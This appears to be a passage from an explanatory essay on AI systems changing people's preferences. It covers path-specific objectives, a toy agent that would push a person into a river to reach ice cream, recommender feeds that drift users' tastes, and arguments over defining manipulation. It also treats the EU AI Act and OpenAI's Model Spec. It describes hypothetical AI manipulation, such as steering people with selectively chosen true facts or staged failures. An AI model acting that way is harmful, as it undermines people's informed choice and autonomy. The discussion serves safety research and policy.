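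### Removing the reward for changing people

A designer can instead remove the system's reason for seeking influence without limiting how much it has. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

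To do this, they score an action a as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have after some default action ā:

- ordinary score: U(a, Z after a)
- path-specific score: U(a, Z after ā)

Showing Bob three videos has an ordinary score of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Scored by the preferences he would have had if the system had done nothing, the videos total −300. The system doesn't show them because converting him no longer raises the score.

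Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but someone is standing in the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds that it is zero, and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, such accidents raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

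This agent gains nothing by getting the person wet, but it isn't trying to keep them dry either, so it may still knock them in while doing something else. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it.

Feeds may fail that condition. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated feed with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and did so to some extent even when the feed picked articles at random. Accurate recommendations show people more of what they like, which in this simulation makes them like it more. To stop the drift, a designer would also need a cap.

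Estimating the score is also difficult. Over more than one step, it depends on how a person who has watched a video would affect the world if they had the preferences of someone who hadn't. No experiment can produce such a person, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these multi-step effects and that calculating them requires a simulation with extra assumptions.

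They suggest three substitutes: simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop, or freezing preferences as they are now. All three may be inaccurate, but they still remove the incentive to change the person, because the system can't change the estimate that way. The counterfactual remedy for rigged learning works on the same principle. This gives path-specific systems an advantage over capped ones. A bad estimate of the baseline can make a capped system exceed its limit, while it makes a path-specific system serve people less well but gives it no incentive to change them.

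The method doesn't solve Derek's problem. Carroll and colleagues class it with natural shifts reward, since it judges events by the preferences people would have had anyway. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the system would still push him to become one. His later misery wouldn't count in the score.

Path-specific objectives allow most probes. The learner could still impose surcharges to find out how much the drinker likes tea, because that information is useful even if the drinker's tastes stay the same. The objective would not reward it for giving away coffee for a month to create a habit it could profit from. The resulting loss of knowledge mainly affects the designers. To find out whether preferences are stable, somebody has to study how people change in response to the system, and the objective does not reward the system for doing so.

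### Whether manipulation has a definition

These proposals restrict either all changes an AI makes to people's preferences or its incentive to make them, partly because nobody has a formula for identifying the bad changes, and two researchers doubt that one exists.

Stuart Armstrong, whose work on rigged learning runs into the same difficulty, asks how an honest and well-meaning AI system would explain something important to a person less intelligent than itself. It would simplify, leave out details, stress what helped the person understand and play down what might confuse them. A skilled manipulator would do the same. Requiring the system to be truthful wouldn't prevent manipulation, since it could mislead people with true statements, or steer them by choosing the order in which it told them the whole truth. Armstrong concludes that the only difference between honest explanation and manipulation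 is whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. But if designers reward the system for that, they are rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, traces the problem to the way people think about free will. Byrnes argues that we feel manipulated when our action seems to start from somebody else's will. If someone lies about what a button does and another person presses it, we attribute the press to the liar. This intuition depends on treating a person's will as uncaused, but upbringing, biology and circumstances cause everyone's desires. The better an AI system could predict people, the less use it would have for the idea of an uncaused will. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. A system that aimed both to achieve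 a goal and to avoid manipulation could push people towards the goal and classify this as counsel.

Byrnes also objects to making a system indifferent to what people end up wanting. A good teacher cares whether the pupil understands, notices confusion and tries another explanation. A system indifferent to the pupil's final beliefs would explain things badly. Designers could respond by treating only preferences as delicate and rewarding the system for improving people's beliefs. Byrnes doubts that beliefs and preferences can be separated so neatly, because learning something new often changes what a person wants.

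One reply to Byrnes is that new information usually changes people's plans rather than the aims behind them. Someone who hears that a shop is closed stops wanting to go there, but still wants bread. A rule could then protect only a person's basic aims. This deals with most everyday advice, but not with a system that picks a long series of facts to shift the aims themselves.

Another reply is to define manipulation as giving people false beliefs, or partial truths that predictably mislead them, for the manipulator's benefit. This definition needs no theory of free will, and it covers the staged failures. But it is hard to say when a partial truth misleads. Suppose a diner expects a meal at one restaurant to be worth 1 and a meal at another to be worth 2, when the true values are 0.5 and 0.67, so the second really is better. If a system shows the diner honest reviews of only the second restaurant,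 the diner will correct that estimate to 0.67, leave the other at 1, and switch to the worse restaurant. Every statement was true, and the diner's beliefs became more accurate overall. Epistemic integrity, as Kanwal and Tran define it, would allow this.

The best reply is to accept much of this argument but point out that people can recognise extreme cases without a definition that covers every case. Armstrong agrees that banning certain practices could help, especially if the system's abilities are limited and its values are close to ours. In Bob's example, the same numbers can describe a conversion that most people would condemn or a fitness programme they would welcome, so a definition based only on how preferences change will fail. But a rule against lying to Bob, or against showing him videos he has asked not to see, doesn't require deciding which preferences are better. Such rules don't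 cover slow, truthful steering, which is the kind Byrnes worries about most.

Banning an AI from changing what people want in any way would limit its ability to learn their values far more than banning lies and staged outcomes, because even a frank question can change someone's mind. The narrower ban rules out only the tests that depend on deception.

### Legal and company rules

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to ban specific practices. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also lead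 someone to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The Act doesn't define "manipulative". According to its preamble, the ban can apply even if the provider didn't intend the harm, and ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself a harmful manipulative practice. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

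This would leave a learner free to run most of the probes in the earlier cases, so little knowledge would be lost. A visible surcharge deceives nobody. A staged failure at a lunch stall is deceptive and impairs an informed decision, but one bad lunch is probably not significant harm. The same test with medicines would be much riskier for the company. The article concerns distorted decisions and doesn't mention preferences, so it gives little protection against slow changes in taste. A feed that gradually changes what people enjoy could fall outside the law altogether if it used no deceptive or subliminal technique.

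OpenAI's rules cover more kinds of influence but bind only OpenAI. Its *Model Spec* (2025) described how the company wanted the models behind its products to behave, including those that other developers build on. The revision of October 29, 2026 made human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models increasingly have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

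A model that has learned a lot about someone's values may privately decide what that person "really" wants. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can mention that they might regret it. But it should only "support that process", and it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

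This limit permits the mildest probes in any of the cases, which are asking a question or mentioning a fact and seeing how the person responds. It restricts what the model may do with its knowledge more than what it can learn. A model that was 95% sure someone would regret the email would still have to let them send it. This lets people correct the 5% of such predictions that are wrong, and the model gets feedback on its errors.

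The rule has no baseline and no cap, so it depends on the model's judgment about which considerations to raise. A model could mention only the consequences that favoured one choice, much like the system that showed the diner reviews of a single restaurant. Mowshowitz complains that many of the revised Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI has also said its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, according to a Reuters report summarised in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Outsiders could test how well later models follow it by presenting them with users who have the same problem but different leanings, and checking whether the models raise the same considerations with each user.
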